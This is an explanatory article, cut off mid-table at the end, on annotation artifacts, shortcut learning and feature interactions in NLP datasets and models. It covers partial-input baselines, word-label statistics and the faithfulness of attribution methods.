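# Annotation artifacts and feature interactions in language models: how to find them and whether attributions show them

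## Artifacts, shortcuts, interactions and attributions

Annotation artifacts are patterns in a labelled dataset that predict the labels only because of how people made the dataset. A language model trained on such data can learn these patterns instead of the intended task. It will still score well on test examples from the same source, so high scores don't show that it has learned the task.

A simple case is the task of predicting whether each of the 50,000 film reviews in the IMDB dataset is positive or negative. Some reviewers include a rating in the text, such as "3 out of 10". Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, trained the language model RoBERTa-large on this task and reached 95.9% accuracy. They then built a tool that searches for a small edit that flips a prediction. In one warm review, the tool replaced "7/10" with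 "4/10", and the prediction turned negative even though all the praise remained. Among 902 very small edits of this kind, ratings came up far more often than their frequency in the reviews would suggest. Ross and colleagues concluded that the model "may ignore the content" of a review that contains a score.

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, trained BERT on 5,000 IMDB reviews and tested it on 100 reviews that each contained a rating. Deleting the rating flipped 9% of the predictions. Subtracting it from ten, so that 1 became 9, flipped 34%. Writing 1 into every positive review and 10 into every negative one flipped 38%. The model clearly used the ratings, but 62 of the 100 predictions stayed the same even with the most misleading rating.

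*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work as having shown that such classifiers largely ignore the review when it contains a rating, but these numbers don't support so strong a claim. The paper also explains that a "3" alone doesn't indicate a negative review, since it could be the number of sequels or murders. The tokens "3", "out", "of" and "10" (a token is the word or word fragment that a model reads as one unit) also predict nothing when they are far apart or in another order. Below, a *feature* is a part of the input that can be present or absent. Each token is a feature, and the rating is informative only as a combination of features.

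Whether a pattern such as the rating is an artifact depends on what the task is, and someone has to decide that first, because it can't be determined from statistics computed on the dataset. Pezeshkpour and colleagues define an artifact as a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but not in an ideal sample of the task the model is meant to learn. They count ratings as artifacts because they take that task to be judging sentiment from free prose, where nobody has written the answer into the text. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) suggests a causal test instead: an association is spurious if changing the feature would not change which label applies. Ratings are not spurious by that test. When Kaushik and colleagues paid people to rewrite reviews so that the opposite label would fit, with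 no unnecessary changes, one of the common edits was to turn "3 stars out of 10" into "8 stars out of 10". They did not test whether any model relied on ratings.

An artifact is a property of data, whereas a *shortcut* is a decision rule that a model learns from its training data and that fails when the data change slightly. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which were smaller, were at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore succeed by using shape, the number of white pixels or location, and testing it on pictures with the same layout cannot distinguish these rules. When Geirhos and colleagues broke the link between location and label, accuracy fell to the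 level of guessing, which showed that the network had learned location.

That location rule is also an *interaction shortcut*, meaning a shortcut whose features predict the label together but predict it weakly or not at all on their own. Knowing only that a shape is in the top half of the picture doesn't help, because stars and moons both appear there, and knowing only that it is on the right doesn't help either, so both facts are needed. "3 out of 10" has the same property in text.

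### Premises and hypotheses

Most of the evidence on artifacts comes from a different task, natural language inference (NLI). Each example pairs two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is *entailment* if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, *contradiction* if it is definitely not true, and *neutral* if it might be true. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI, a large NLI dataset from 2015. They saw a premise, typically an image caption, and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label.

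*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a premise and the three hypotheses a worker wrote for it. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The entailed hypothesis is "There are at least three people on a loading dock", the neutral one is "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family", and the contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

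Under this procedure every premise appears with all three labels, so the premise alone carries no information about the answer. The hypothesis alone shouldn't carry any either, since its truth depends on the scene the premise describes. Because the label depends on both sentences, a model that does NLI properly must combine features across them, so finding an interaction inside a model is not by itself evidence of a shortcut.

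In practice the hypotheses often reveal the label, because workers under time pressure fall into habits. The bamboo set shows three of these habits: vaguer numbers for entailment, an invented purpose for neutral, and a "not" for contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns annotation artifacts and suspect that the instructions caused some of them. The example in the SNLI guidelines had a premise about two dogs running through a field, an entailed hypothesis that mentioned "animals outdoors", and a neutral one that added "to catch a stick". The words *animal* and *outdoors* were among the strongest signs of entailment in the finished dataset.

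### How to measure an interaction

Measuring what features contribute together, beyond what they contribute separately, usually starts with a *value function*, v(S), which is the model's output when only the features in the set S are kept and a mask token or some other blank replaces the rest. The output must be a single number. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to 50 open-source large language models. It uses the log-odds of the correct answer, log(p/(1−p)), which is zero when the probability p is one half.

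For two features, the *pairwise interaction* is

v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅),

where v(∅) is the output with both features masked. The formula takes the joint effect of the two features, v({1,2}) − v(∅), and subtracts the effect that each has alone. Subtracting both single effects removes v(∅) once too often, which is why it comes back with a plus sign at the end.

Suppose a sentiment model reads the phrase "not good" and v is the log-odds of a positive label. The values below are invented.

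| Words kept | v |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| good | 2 |
| not | −0.5 |
| not good | −1.5 |

The interaction is −1.5 − 2 − (−0.5) + 0 = −3. If the two words' scores simply added up, the phrase would score 1.5, but it scores −1.5, which is 3 lower. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) defines the same quantity as a difference of differences. Adding "good" to an empty input raises the score by 2, while adding it after "not" lowers the score by 1, so the interaction is −1 − 2 = −3.

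A negative interaction means that the pair scores lower than the separate effects would predict, a positive one means that it scores higher, and zero means that the effects add. *Faith-Shap* (2022) reports a positive interaction between "blown" and "away" in a review whose writer was "completely blown away" by a film. The interaction scored between 0.29 and 0.35 on three indices that average the pairwise interaction over different surroundings. On the one index that also scored single words, "blown" scored 0.146.

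The sign of an interaction is easy to mistake for the sentiment of the pair. If "great" and "superb" are each worth 2 alone and 2.5 together, their interaction is −1.5 because the second word mostly repeats the first, but the phrase is still strongly positive. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) reports that most of the influential pairs in a price-prediction model were substitutes like these. When the predicted price was below average, the single effects were negative and the interactions positive. The sign also depends on which output v measures. If v were the log-odds of a *negative* label, "not good" would have an interaction of +3.

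Whether two words interact can depend on the scale used to measure the model's output, so a claim that they do or don't is incomplete without the scale. For example, if two words each add 2 to the log-odds and together add 4, their interaction is exactly zero in log-odds. Suppose the same model gives a probability of 0.50 with neither word, 0.88 with either word alone and 0.98 with both. The interaction in probabilities is then 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28.

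Real sentences have more than two words, and then one has to decide what happens to the others. Keeping some surrounding set T in all four terms gives the interaction in that context, and it can change with T: in "not only good", the word "only" undoes most of what "not" does to "good". Larger groups also need terms of their own. Qin and colleagues use the general formula

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|S′|) v(S′), summed over all subsets S′ of S,

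which reduces to the four-term version for a pair. Consider a rating split into three features, "3", "out of" and "10", and a model whose score moves only when all three are present. Every pairwise interaction measured against a fully masked background is then zero, and the whole effect sits in the three-way term. Someone who checked only pairs would miss it. Checking everything is expensive, since n features have 2ⁿ subsets and each needs its own run of the model.

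All of this assumes that v(S) measures what it is supposed to measure. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a masked input may be unlike anything in the model's training data, in which case the change in output partly reflects how the model handles unfamiliar inputs. Their remedy is to train with masks from the start. v is an imperfect measure for a model trained in the ordinary way.

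### Attributions and faithfulness

Most people who inspect a model look at an *attribution* rather than a table of interactions. An attribution gives each input feature one score for its importance to a prediction, and is often drawn as coloured highlights over the text. In one simple version, which Madsen and colleagues adopt, a word's score is the output for the full input minus the output with that word masked. For "not good" this gives −1.5 − 2 = −3.5 for "not" and −1.5 − (−0.5) = −1 for "good". There are many other attribution methods, and they can give conflicting scores.

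In this model, "good" does lower the score when it comes after "not". A reader may still object to the −1, because "good" is a positive word and highlighting it as evidence for a negative review looks like a mistake. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did. The −1 has low plausibility, but it is faithful as an answer to "what happens if I mask this word?"

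Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about the reverse case, in which an explanation looks sensible but has little to do with how the model reached its prediction. Their example is a judge who sees such an explanation alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because highlighted content words would go with correct answers, even though the highlights would not explain any of the predictions. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg reject both human ratings of explanations and user performance as tests of faithfulness. Correct labels can't test faithfulness either, since an explanation of a wrong prediction should be faithful to the error.

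Jacovi and Goldberg also identify an assumption behind highlights, which they do not endorse, that different parts of the input contribute independently. Phrases such as "not good" and "3 out of 10" violate it. They expect no explanation of a complex model to be perfectly faithful, and instead of dismissing highlights as useless, they ask for graded measures that could be used to establish when a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. Inputs where words interact are an obvious place to apply such a measure.

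### Three questions

Someone who suspects an artifact has three things to find out, in this order:

1. Is the pattern in the data?
2. Does the trained model use it?
3. Does the explanation show that use?

A feature can predict the label in a dataset without the model using it. In the star and moon pictures, size predicted the label as well as location did, but the network did not use size. Pezeshkpour and colleagues make the same point about text. A model may or may not exploit a given artifact, and we cannot determine which from a statistic computed on the dataset alone.

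A yes to the second question doesn't settle the third either. Bastings and colleagues ran four common attribution methods on one sentence and one BERT sentiment model. One method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth gave it a middling score. Some of that spread comes from different definitions of importance, but a developer would have learned very little from the scores about whether the model had linked the name to a label.

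The IMDB ratings show that the last step can be difficult even when the first two answers are yes. On the same 100 reviews, Pezeshkpour and colleagues counted how often a number from 1 to 10 appeared among the five highest-scoring tokens. This happened in 64% of reviews with one attribution method and 78% with another. Reversing the rating, the most extreme change tested, flipped only 38% of the predictions, so for at least 40 reviews the second method ranked a number near the top although the reversal left the prediction unchanged. Those rankings could be correct, since a rating can shift a score without changing the prediction, or the method may tend to rank numbers highly whether or not the model relies on them. A highlighted "3" also doesn't show whether the model read it together with "out of 10".

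## Checking a dataset for single-word and partial-input artifacts

Two quick checks can largely establish whether the pattern is in the data. One is to train a model on only a part of the input that shouldn't be enough to work out the label. The other is to count how often each word appears with each label.

### Partial-input baselines

A *partial-input baseline* is a model that sees only part of each example, both in training and in testing. To run one:

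1. Choose a part of the input that should carry no information about the label on its own. In SNLI this is the hypothesis.
2. Remove everything else from the training and test examples, and keep the labels.
3. Train an ordinary text classifier on what is left.
4. Compare its test accuracy with the accuracy of always giving the most common label.
5. If it does better, work out what it used before calling the result an artifact.

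Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that looks at which words and pairs of neighbouring words occur in a text, on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% of SNLI right, where always giving the most common label gets 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied premises, it got 53.9% and 52.3%, where always giving the most common label gets about 35%. Some of the correct answers are lucky guesses, so the SNLI figure doesn't mean that two thirds of the hypotheses contain a clue. A classifier that used clues to label half of the examples correctly and guessed the rest at random would also score about 67%.

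The clues come from the workers' habits. To write an entailed hypothesis, they replaced a specific word with a general one (a guitar became an instrument) or deleted words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. For neutral hypotheses, they added details, such as *tall*, *sad* or a clause with *because*, which made the sentences longer. The median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. For contradictions, they used *nobody* or *no*, or wrote that people were sleeping. The captions usually describe an activity, and "sleeping" contradicts nearly any activity.

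Gururangan and colleagues then split the test sets into examples that fastText got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"), and ran three full NLI models on both. The best model scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. They took this as evidence that the full models relied heavily on the same clues. The gap supports this, but the hard part probably also contains more examples that are difficult for other reasons, such as ambiguity. Keeping only the hard examples doesn't produce a clean dataset. For example, removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word in entailed and neutral hypotheses, so it becomes a clue for those labels.

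Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same check on ten NLI datasets with a small neural network. It beat the most common label on six of them:

| Dataset | Origin of the examples | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | people wrote the hypotheses | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | people wrote the hypotheses | 55.5% | 35.5% |
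| SPR | converted from another task | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | people labelled ready-made pairs | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | people labelled ready-made pairs | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | converted from another task | 61.1% | 57.5% |

The gains over always guessing the most common label, relative to that baseline's accuracy, are largest on the two datasets where people wrote the hypotheses. On the other datasets, the network used other cues. A program made FN+ by replacing a word in a sentence with a supposed paraphrase, which often broke the grammar ("That is the way the system creations"). Poliak and colleagues read samples by hand and found that 88% of the hypotheses the network had correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it had correctly labelled as not entailed.

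The SPR result may not be an artifact. The hypotheses in SPR are about properties of people and things in an event. Without seeing the event, the network correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient", as anyone who knows what experts and campaigns are could do. Step 5 is needed because a high score shows that labels can be predicted from the hypotheses alone, but not whether this is due to a defect in the data or to ordinary knowledge. A low score doesn't rule out artifacts either, since such baselines can miss patterns that span both parts of the input.

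### When language models write the examples

Many datasets now contain text written by language models, which have habits too. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received. Each model wrote hypotheses for a third of the SNLI training premises. Proebsting and Poliak then trained BERT on the hypotheses alone:

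| Writer | Accuracy from the hypothesis alone |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% |
| Llama 2 | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 96% |

The problem was repetition, not bad labels. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of them. Some of the giveaway words came from the example in the instructions, as had happened with the crowd workers. In a hand check of 300 pairs, Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than for SNLI.

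In their longer paper, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), Proebsting and Poliak also tested a simple word-counting classifier that used only the ten most informative words. It was more than 60% accurate on each of the model-written datasets, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label. The BERT model they had trained on SNLI's human-written hypotheses was 88% accurate on GPT-4's hypotheses, compared with 72% on SNLI itself. GPT-4's hypotheses therefore seem to contain much the same patterns as the crowd workers', but more consistently.

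Models can also sometimes answer multiple-choice questions without seeing the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the list of choices alone. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four choices each, it got 39%, where chance is 25%. On MMLU-Pro, which adds wrong answers written by GPT-4 Turbo to bring the number of choices to ten, its accuracy rose to 41%, although chance is only 10%. It reached 61% on a version of MMLU in which a language model had written both the questions and the choices.

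Chandak and colleagues also show why the baseline has to be trained rather than just prompted. Qwen3-4B got 23% when they prompted it with only the MMLU-Pro choices, compared with 41% when they trained it. An earlier team had filtered the HellaSwag benchmark to make it harder to answer from the choices alone. Prompted models did worse on the filtered version, but a trained model did better, with 93% compared with 87% on the original.

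*SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces an NLI dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, relies on the weaker kind of check. Two prompted Gemma models that saw only the hypotheses got F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 21% to 29%. The paper treats this as evidence that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts, because random guessing would score 33%. But if the scores are averaged over three equally common labels, a model that always answers "neutral" would score about 17%, however many clues the hypotheses contain. The prompted models also had no chance to learn this dataset's clues, so their low scores are weak evidence that the clues don't exist.

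Conversely, capable models can do well on partial inputs without relying on artifacts. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 large language models only the answer choices, and all of them beat chance. GPT-5 got 56% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. The written reasoning of three of the models showed that they sometimes guessed the missing question and then answered it. When a model did this on ARC, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time if its answer was right and 9% of the time if its answer was wrong.

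Other successes were shallow. Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as options, and it picked the engine, reasoning that only the engine doesn't belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, which was also a correct answer to the question, the model answered incorrectly. Written reasoning isn't always an accurate record of how a model reached its answer, so the split between shallow and respectable successes is uncertain. This uncertainty is a reason to look for defects in the data with simple classifiers, such as bag-of-words models, which can't reconstruct a missing question.

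Builders of synthetic datasets have started to run such checks routinely. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes one for synthetic legal messages. A classifier that sees only surface features, such as length or the presence of a phrase, must not predict a label better than it would if the labels were randomly shuffled. The developers also plant known shortcuts to check that the test catches them, because a dataset might otherwise pass only because there is too little data to detect a shortcut. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect made-up citations, sets a fixed margin instead. A classifier that saw only title length, number of authors and year did 4.6 percentage points better than always guessing the most common label, just under the 5 points that the paper counts as an exploitable shortcut.

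### Counting words

A partial-input baseline shows that there are clues but not what they are. The obvious next step is to list the words that go with each label. Gururangan and colleagues ranked them by *pointwise mutual information* (PMI):

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

This equals log [ p(label | word) / p(label) ], so it compares how common a label is among examples with the word to how common it is overall. It is zero if the word makes no difference. With three equally common labels, its maximum is log 3, or about 1.1, which occurs when a word appears with only one label.

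This score overrates rare words. A word that occurs once has only one label, so a typo that appears once gets the maximum score. A word that occurs 900 times, 400 of them in contradictions, gets only log(0.444/0.333) = 0.29, although it is much better evidence of a pattern. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to all the counts, which pulls the scores of rare words towards zero. Poliak and colleagues dropped words with fewer than five occurrences, then took the words most skewed towards one label and sorted them by frequency. These fixes work well enough to find the most blatant words, but the choices of 100 and five are arbitrary.

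Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replaced the cut-offs with a standard statistical test. If a word has nothing to do with the label, then in a balanced three-label dataset a third of its occurrences should fall under each label, give or take some random variation. The test measures how far the observed share p̂ is from the expected share p₀, in units of that random variation:

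z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where n is the number of times the word occurs. For the word with 400 contradictions out of 900, the difference is 0.444 − 0.333 = 0.111. The square root is √(0.222/900) = 0.0157, so z is about 7.1. If the word had occurred only 90 times, 40 of them in contradictions, the share would be the same but z would be 2.2. For a word that occurs once, z is 1.4.

The threshold for z depends on how many words one tests. With 28,000 words, the size of SNLI's vocabulary, some will have a large z by chance. Gardner and colleagues used a 1% significance level with a Bonferroni correction, which divides that 1% by the number of tests and gives a threshold of about 5. Of the two example words, only the one with 900 occurrences passes, with a z well above the threshold.

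The z-statistics show far more skewed words in SNLI than a PMI ranking does, and many of them are ordinary. The two words with the highest z for the neutral label were "for" and "to", and the highest for entailment was "there". These words are easy to miss on a PMI list because their skew is slight, but they occur so often that the skew is very unlikely to be chance.

The test can also flag common words that are barely skewed. A word that occurs 90,000 times passes the threshold if 34.2% of its occurrences fall under one label, although knowing that the word is present then tells you almost nothing about the label. A high z means that the skew is real but doesn't show how large it is, so it makes sense to report p̂ as well. Gardner and colleagues also counted a word twice if it appeared twice in one example. Those two occurrences aren't independent because they share a label, so z is somewhat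 too large for words that people repeat.

Both methods miss any pattern that nobody thought to count. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) counts pairs of neighbouring words as well as single words, and reports that every hypothesis containing "nobody is" in its NLI data is labelled a contradiction. *UNMASK* (2026) has a language model read batches of training texts without their labels and propose surface patterns. The model also writes a small true-or-false test in code for each pattern, so that a program can count the pattern like a word.

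### Do models pick up the skewed words?

A skewed word in the data is a problem only if the model uses it. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) reports that 79% to 91% of synthetic patent texts contained the name of a label, compared with 50% of real ones. The names were an obvious clue for a classifier, but they turned out to matter little. Most of the benefit from the synthetic data remained after the names were masked and the classifier was retrained.

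For SNLI, Gardner and colleagues tested the model directly. They took ALBERT, a small relative of BERT, after training on SNLI, and gave it inputs that consisted of a single word, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once the other way round. For each label they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The average probability that the model gave to the label was higher for the high-z words by

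- 14.7 percentage points for entailment,
- 7.9 points for neutral,
- 12.5 points for contradiction.

The difference for entailment was only 2.2 points with another model on RTE, an NLI dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI. Gardner and colleagues attributed this to the smaller amount of data.

So the model had learned something from the skew, but it is less clear how much this matters for real examples. Gardner and colleagues used one-word inputs because swapping words inside real sentences would have produced nonsense, and they warn that such inputs are very unnatural. A model that leans towards contradiction when it sees only "nobody" may still interpret the word correctly in a full sentence. Checking this requires a separate test that edits words in context.

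### Why more data doesn't help

Gardner and colleagues use a simple model of data collection to show that the skew doesn't go away in a larger dataset. In their example, someone writes film reviews for a dataset with two labels. At first, half of the drafts with the word "amazing" are positive and half are negative. But a negative review with "amazing" feels odd to the writer, who throws such drafts away with probability r and starts again.

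For every positive draft with the word, which the writer always keeps, there is one negative draft, which survives with probability 1 − r. The share of positive reviews among those with "amazing" is therefore

p = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

The share of reviews with the word that are positive is one half when r = 0, two thirds when r = 0.5, and one when r = 1. Gardner and colleagues only need the model to give roughly the same result as real writing habits do, and they don't claim that anyone actually writes this way.

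The formula doesn't depend on the number of reviews, so collecting more brings the observed share closer to 1/(2 − r), not to one half. (The variance of the observed share is (1 − r)/((2 − r)²n). The paper prints the fraction without n squared, which looks like a slip and doesn't affect the argument.) Since the random variation shrinks while the skew stays, z grows with the square root of n. If the writer throws away one in ten of the odd drafts, p is 0.526. After 100 reviews with the word, z is about 0.5, too small for a test to detect. After 10,000 it is about 5.3, above the threshold used for SNLI.

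Larger datasets will therefore fail the test on more words, even if the people who made them were no more biased. Gardner and colleagues note that the test finds many fewer skewed words in a random quarter of SNLI than in the whole dataset. The weaker patterns are still in that quarter, but it is too small for the test to detect them.

Using more writers helps if their habits differ, because the skews then partly cancel out. It doesn't help with habits they share, such as those they pick up from the same instructions. Language models may share many habits. In Proebsting and Poliak's experiments, BERT trained on Llama 2's hypotheses scored 81% on GPT-4's but only 58% on SNLI's, so mixing the output of several models might remove less of the skew than hoped.

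### Editing the examples

Another remedy is to make small changes to existing examples and label them again. Gardner and colleagues worked out when this should remove the skew. The important quantity is the share of edits that change the label, which they call the *edit sensitivity*, s. Take a word that the edits leave in place, and let p be the share of its original examples with a positive label. After editing, the share is

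p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

If s is one half, this equals one half for any p. If s is 1, it equals 1 − p, so the skew is the same size but in the opposite direction. People who edit examples should therefore aim to change the label about half the time. The full proof assumes that words, edits and label changes are independent of each other. Gardner and colleagues admit that no human editing of real text can satisfy this assumption, and they offer the result as a guideline.

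Two existing sets of edited examples fit it well. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a paragraph, and many words in its original questions are skewed towards "yes". Editors changed the answer a little under half the time (the median sensitivity over words was 0.43), and almost none of the words in the edited questions had a detectable skew. In a set of edited IMDB reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many skewed words as the originals.

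### Is every single-word correlation spurious?

The test rests on a strong claim by Gardner and colleagues that all language understanding tasks should be treated as *competency problems*, meaning tasks where no single feature tells you anything about the label. In their view, even "amazing" shouldn't count as evidence that a review is positive, since a competent reader knows it can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. They accept that a model built only to sort reviews would benefit from using the word, because their claim is about data used to teach machines to understand language or to test whether they do.

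Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this groups very different correlations together. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" leaves the review positive, but changing it to "the pizza was greasy" doesn't. One would want a model to ignore only "pizza", but p(label | word) doesn't distinguish between the two words.

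He also shows that a word can matter a great deal without being correlated with the label at all. Suppose a dataset consists of these four sentences in equal numbers:

| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| The pizza was delicious | positive |
| The pizza was disappointing | negative |
| The pizza wasn't delicious | negative |
| The pizza wasn't disappointing | positive |

Every word occurs equally often with both labels, so the z-test finds nothing, yet changing either the verb or the adjective always changes the label. This is a competency problem, and it requires perfect balance. Half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones must contain a negation. Real reviewers write "delicious" about food they like far more often than "wasn't disappointing", and it would be strange to call that a bias. A realistic grammar adds many more such conditions, and Eisenstein concludes that data without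 any single-word correlations will be extremely rare.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make a similar distinction with two probabilities. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the label would change if you replaced the feature with something else that fits. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would change that example's label to the one being tested. The name "Spielberg" in a film review scores low on both. The word "not" in NLI often scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. Given the premise that a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time", the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" is a contradiction, but it stops being one if you remove "not". Adding "not" to another hypothesis won't reliably make it a contradiction.

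A model should ignore an irrelevant word such as "Spielberg", but it has to read a necessary one such as "not" without answering "contradiction" whenever the word appears. Joshi and colleagues compared the two kinds of feature in an experiment on MultiNLI. They added "!!" to a quarter of the examples, 90% of them neutral, as the irrelevant feature, and used the word overlap between premise and hypothesis as the necessary one. Removing "!!" from the model's internal representation of the text did little harm, but removing the overlap caused a large drop in accuracy on the examples they measured, those where the overlap points to the wrong label. Balancing the data also had limited success with the necessary feature.

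Despite these objections, the z-test is still useful for listing words that may be artifacts, but someone who knows the task then has to judge whether replacing each word would change the correct label. Replacing "Spielberg" would almost never change it, so the correlation can be removed. Replacing "nobody" in SNLI often would, because part of the word's link to contradiction comes from its meaning. The rest comes from workers who used it as an easy way to write contradictions, and the count alone can't separate the two.

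## Checking a dataset for artifacts that only appear in combinations

The checks in the previous section test one word or one part of the input at a time. A dataset can pass all of them and still contain an artifact that predicts every label, if the artifact only appears when two places in the input are considered together.

### Nine pairs of code words

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built two altered versions of SNLI to demonstrate this. For the cruder one, they made three copies of every example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced each copy's premise with the name of its label. A model that gets only the hypothesis can't beat chance, because every hypothesis appears equally often with each label. But a premise-only baseline would reveal the artifact immediately.

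For the other version, they split the clue. They put one of the code words A, C and E in the premise and one of B, D and F in the hypothesis, and chose the pair to match the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

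Each row and each column contains every label once. If the nine pairs are equally common, each label has a probability of 1/3 for an example with A in the premise, and the same is true for the other five code words. The two code words together determine the label.

Each label in the table can be found by subtraction. If A, C and E are numbered 0, 1 and 2, and B, D and F are numbered the same way, subtracting the premise's number from the hypothesis's number, and adding 3 if the result is negative, gives the label. The answer is 0 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 2 for contradiction.

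Feng and colleagues also describe a dataset that contains only these nine pairs. Both partial-input baselines score at chance on it, while a model with the full input can get every example right. Counting words doesn't reveal the pattern either, because the z-statistic of every code word is exactly zero. A failed baseline therefore only shows that one model found no usable pattern in the part of the input it was given.

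### One noun from the premise

Real datasets have patterns like this too. Feng and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI's hypotheses alone, then on the hypotheses plus the last noun of each premise, and finally on the full input:

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | 70.10% |
| Hypothesis and last noun of the premise | 74.6% |
| Hypothesis and premise | 88.28% |

Adding a single noun from the premise to the hypothesis closes about a quarter of the performance gap between using the hypothesis alone and using the full input. The noun can't predict the label by itself, because every premise in SNLI appears with all three labels. The gain must therefore come from combinations of the noun with words in the hypothesis.

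Feng and colleagues describe the 4.5-point gain as solving 15% of the "hard" examples, meaning the 29.9% that the hypothesis-only model gets wrong (4.5/29.9 = 0.15). The 15% is a net figure. If the second model gets some examples wrong that the first got right, it must have solved more than 15% of the hard ones. Some of those would be luck, since two separately trained models always disagree on some examples.

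One of the newly solved examples has the premise "A young boy hanging on a pole smiling at the camera" and the hypothesis "The young boy is crying." The hypothesis-only model answered "entailment". With the word "camera" added, the model correctly answered "contradiction", although that word doesn't indicate whether anyone is crying. To find out why, Feng and colleagues looked up the training examples that were most similar in BERT's internal representation. For the hypothesis-only model, these were captions about crying children, which entail that a boy is crying. With "camera" added, they were contradictions whose premises mentioned a camera, and in two of the three a child was smiling at it. People in SNLI's captions tend to smile at cameras, so the model could apparently guess from "camera" that the boy was smiling. However, the similar training examples are only suggestive evidence of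 how the model reached its answer.

Feng and colleagues call the whole gain an artifact because the extra noun looks useless to a person, but that seems too strong. In another of their examples, the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is "A boy is playing with toys", and a person could reasonably guess that the boy has a toy train. Similarly, a premise that ends in "guitar" is evidence for a hypothesis about an instrument. The 4.5 points probably mix artifacts with sensible guesses.

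### The trouble with testing every pair

One could simply repeat the word count for pairs of words. A vocabulary of 28,000 words, like SNLI's, has 28,000 × 27,999 / 2 = 391,986,000 pairs. (It also has about 3.7 trillion triples.)

Testing pairs of words instead of individual words requires a higher z threshold, but not much higher. With the Bonferroni correction from the previous section, the significance level per test is 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ for 28,000 words, which corresponds to a z of 4.96. For 392 million pairs, it is 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹, which corresponds to a z of 6.57.

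The bigger problem is that most pairs are rare. Rearranging the formula for z gives the number of occurrences needed to detect a skew:

n = z² · p₀(1 − p₀) / (p̂ − p₀)²

With three equally common labels, p₀ is 1/3, and the numbers are as follows:

| Share of the most common label | Occurrences needed for a word | Occurrences needed for a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1,230 | 2,158 |
| 50% | 197 | 345 |
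| 67% | 49 | 86 |
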